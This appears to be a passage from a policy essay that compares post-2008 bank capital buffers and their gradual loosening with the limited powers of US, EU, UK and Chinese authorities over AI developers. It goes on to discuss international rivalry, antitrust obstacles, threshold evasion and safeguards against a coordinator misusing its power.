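After 2008, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion but left the Fed some discretion over banks above $100 billion, and in 2019 the Fed relaxed its rules for many of the banks in between. Supporters said that mid-sized banks had not caused the crisis and could lend the money they were spending on compliance. SVB's chief executive had made the same argument to the Senate in 2015. The Fed's review estimated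 that under the old liquidity rule, SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the easily sold assets it was required to hold in December 2022, and 17% short two months later. The shortfall would have given supervisors a clear reason to act, though perhaps not enough time.

Even the 2023 banking crisis did not lead to higher capital requirements. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed raising large banks' common equity requirements by about 16%, but they never adopted the plan. Banks argued that they would have to lend less and that the plan exaggerated some risks, and they ran television advertisements against it.

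Regulators loosened the leverage rule instead. It had required the main banking subsidiaries of the largest groups to have capital worth 6% of their exposures, including government bonds. The new rule requires at most 4%. Regulators said the old rule no longer served as a backstop and discouraged banks from trading government bonds, especially in a crisis, when the market needs buyers. When they proposed the change, they estimated that it would lower the subsidiaries' capital requirements by about $210 billion but the parent groups' by less than 2%, so most of the money could move within a group but not out to shareholders. Michael Barr, who voted against the proposal, objected that the subsidiaries' capital protects depositors and the insurance fund.

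In December 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. It judged that banks had become less risky and that lower requirements would support lending. For the example bank, one percentage point is 6 of capital, less than half of its unforeseen loss of 15.

American resolution plans are under pressure too. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, suggested in January 2026 that large banks might stop filing them with the FDIC, according to Hill (2026), in *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*. In May the FDIC and the Fed reported no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Gould abstained from the vote to release the findings and called the process a "significant burden without commensurate value",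 according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). The improvised rescues of 2023 give his view some support, though Zhang concludes from them that officials need more practice rather than fewer plans.

Designation of systemic companies has proved the least durable. In 2013 and 2014, a council of American regulators designated four nonbank financial companies as systemically important. A court overturned MetLife's designation, GE Capital shrank enough to be released, and the council had released the other two by late 2018. Mehta adds that the council made designation easier in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of that change. Mehta's proposed special tier for AI companies would depend on the same kind of decision.

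Some of these cuts may be sensible corrections, because mistakes in a rule that nobody could relax would stay in place. But in quiet years it is hard to tell a correction from a harmful weakening of the rules, because the best evidence for a requirement comes only with the next crisis.

### What AI authorities can compel

AI regulators have much less to defend. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 forbids federal agencies to require licences or advance clearance for AI products (Defense One, 2026). Companies may choose to show the government certain models before release. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that the final order cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Agencies will decide which models count by using a classified test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest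 executive order* (2026), so outsiders will have no way to check those decisions.

In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to adopt internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the findings. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps. One academic they interviewed thought it left room for innovation in safety as well as capabilities, while another said that only liability, regulation and an end to racing would reduce the risks. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

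A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will coordinate AI policy. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Central banks, by contrast, are usually largely independent of the executive. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the president had not said what powers the task force would have.

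States have gone further. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, not all yet in force, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, typically within 72 hours or 15 days, and within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, but such a requirement can be dropped before a bill becomes law. CSIS recounts that New York's legislators dropped a similar one after fierce opposition, and that California's added one and then removed it.

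| Authority | What it can compel from developers | Could it require a standing buffer? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; it tests models by agreement with five companies | No |
| US states | Safety frameworks and incident reports; outside evaluation in Illinois | Only through new laws, which Congress could override |
| EU AI Office | Information, access to models, risk reduction, withdrawal from the market | Partly, through its demands on each developer |
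| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it also tests by agreement | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and registration before many public launches; suspension of a service | Probably, for services offered to the public |

The EU comes closest to having a bank regulator's powers over AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the EU's AI Office could tell a developer that its safety margin was too thin. Requiring every developer to keep, say, 10% of its safety staff free would probably need new legislation. China's regulator has more control over what reaches the public, but its reviews focus on content, and its rules for generative AI exempt models that a company uses only for its own research.

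Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal powers over AI. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care, but would override state laws. An emergency power to block dangerous models wouldn't make a developer keep spare engineers or a hospital keep a fallback.

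After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional oversight and advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check those commitments against what they tell regulators. The advice is sound, but it suggests how voluntary buffers could shrink, since companies are safer promising less.

### Rivalry between countries and companies

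A country that requires buffers may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Trump has described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything, because America was ahead.

Mehta proposes to follow Basel, with common minimum standards, a public record of each country's progress, and agreements between countries to recognise one another's rules. Export controls would put pressure on countries that stayed out. Mehta thinks alignment among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would achieve much of the plan's aim. The plan currently lacks its most important member, the United States, which rejects even a domestic licensing rule.

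The EU can still set terms for any company that sells there, much as countries apply their buffer rates to foreign banks' local lending. That gives it influence over released products, but far less over the models that developers keep for their own research. Mehta wants to cover those models first, and they largely fall outside the AI Act.

Competition law makes it hard for developers to agree among themselves to slow down or keep reserves. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. The worry behind the law is reasonable, since companies that agree to delay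 products may also keep prices high. A public requirement avoids much of the problem. Regulators set banks' capital ratios, so banks don't negotiate them with one another.

### Activity that moves out of reach

Strict rules can also push an activity towards companies the rules don't cover. In the 1970s American law capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, so savers moved money into money market funds, which paid more and had no capital buffers. When investors rushed to withdraw from those funds in September 2008, the Treasury had to guarantee them. Such "shadow banking" kept growing after the reforms. Buchak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that lenders outside the banking system nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and that regulation of banks explained about 60% of the growth.

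Frontier AI is harder to move in this way because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, but developers could still arrange their work to stay below a threshold. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by companies with revenue of at least $500 million. A large developer might leave risky experiments to a small contractor, much as banks once put exposures into separate vehicles. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. Mehta would adjust the boundary as technology changes and include the main providers of computing power. These providers could see a large training run whichever company ordered it, but not what people do with a model after downloading it.

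### The danger of a powerful coordinator

An authority strong enough to resist the companies could misuse its strength. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on what companies' models can do, force companies to help its intelligence services, demand hidden access to models, or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. A voluntary reporting system would not remove the danger, because a later government could make the system compulsory.

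Mehta proposes several safeguards:

- a law that limits the use of reported data to safety, with penalties for other uses
- reports that leave out model files, users' data and trade secrets
- an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, and published accounts of who has looked at the data
- a right to challenge designations and emergency decisions in court
- an expiry date, after which the legislature must renew the scheme

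The limits on data are the most convincing, since nobody can misuse information that the coordinator never collected. But a coordinator who can't examine a model has to trust the developer's description of it. Court review helps both honest and evasive companies, as MetLife's case showed.

Heavy requirements could entrench the largest companies as well. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of revenue from a developer that brings in $50 billion and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. OpenAI itself called in 2023 for powerful models to be licensed. Besides lighter rules for small developers, Mehta proposes a supervised space where start-ups can experiment, free compliance tools, and grants for non-profit developers. Officials would have to disclose private meetings and wait before taking jobs with large companies, to keep those companies from capturing the regulator.

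The expiry date conflicts most directly with a standing buffer. It protects the public from a coordinator that has gone wrong, but it also ends the buffer if legislators do nothing, which is most likely after several years without an accident. A law could let the coordinator's power to collect data expire unless legislators renewed it, but keep the buffer in place until they voted to change it. Companies would still lobby against the buffer in quiet years, but they would have to win a vote to change it.
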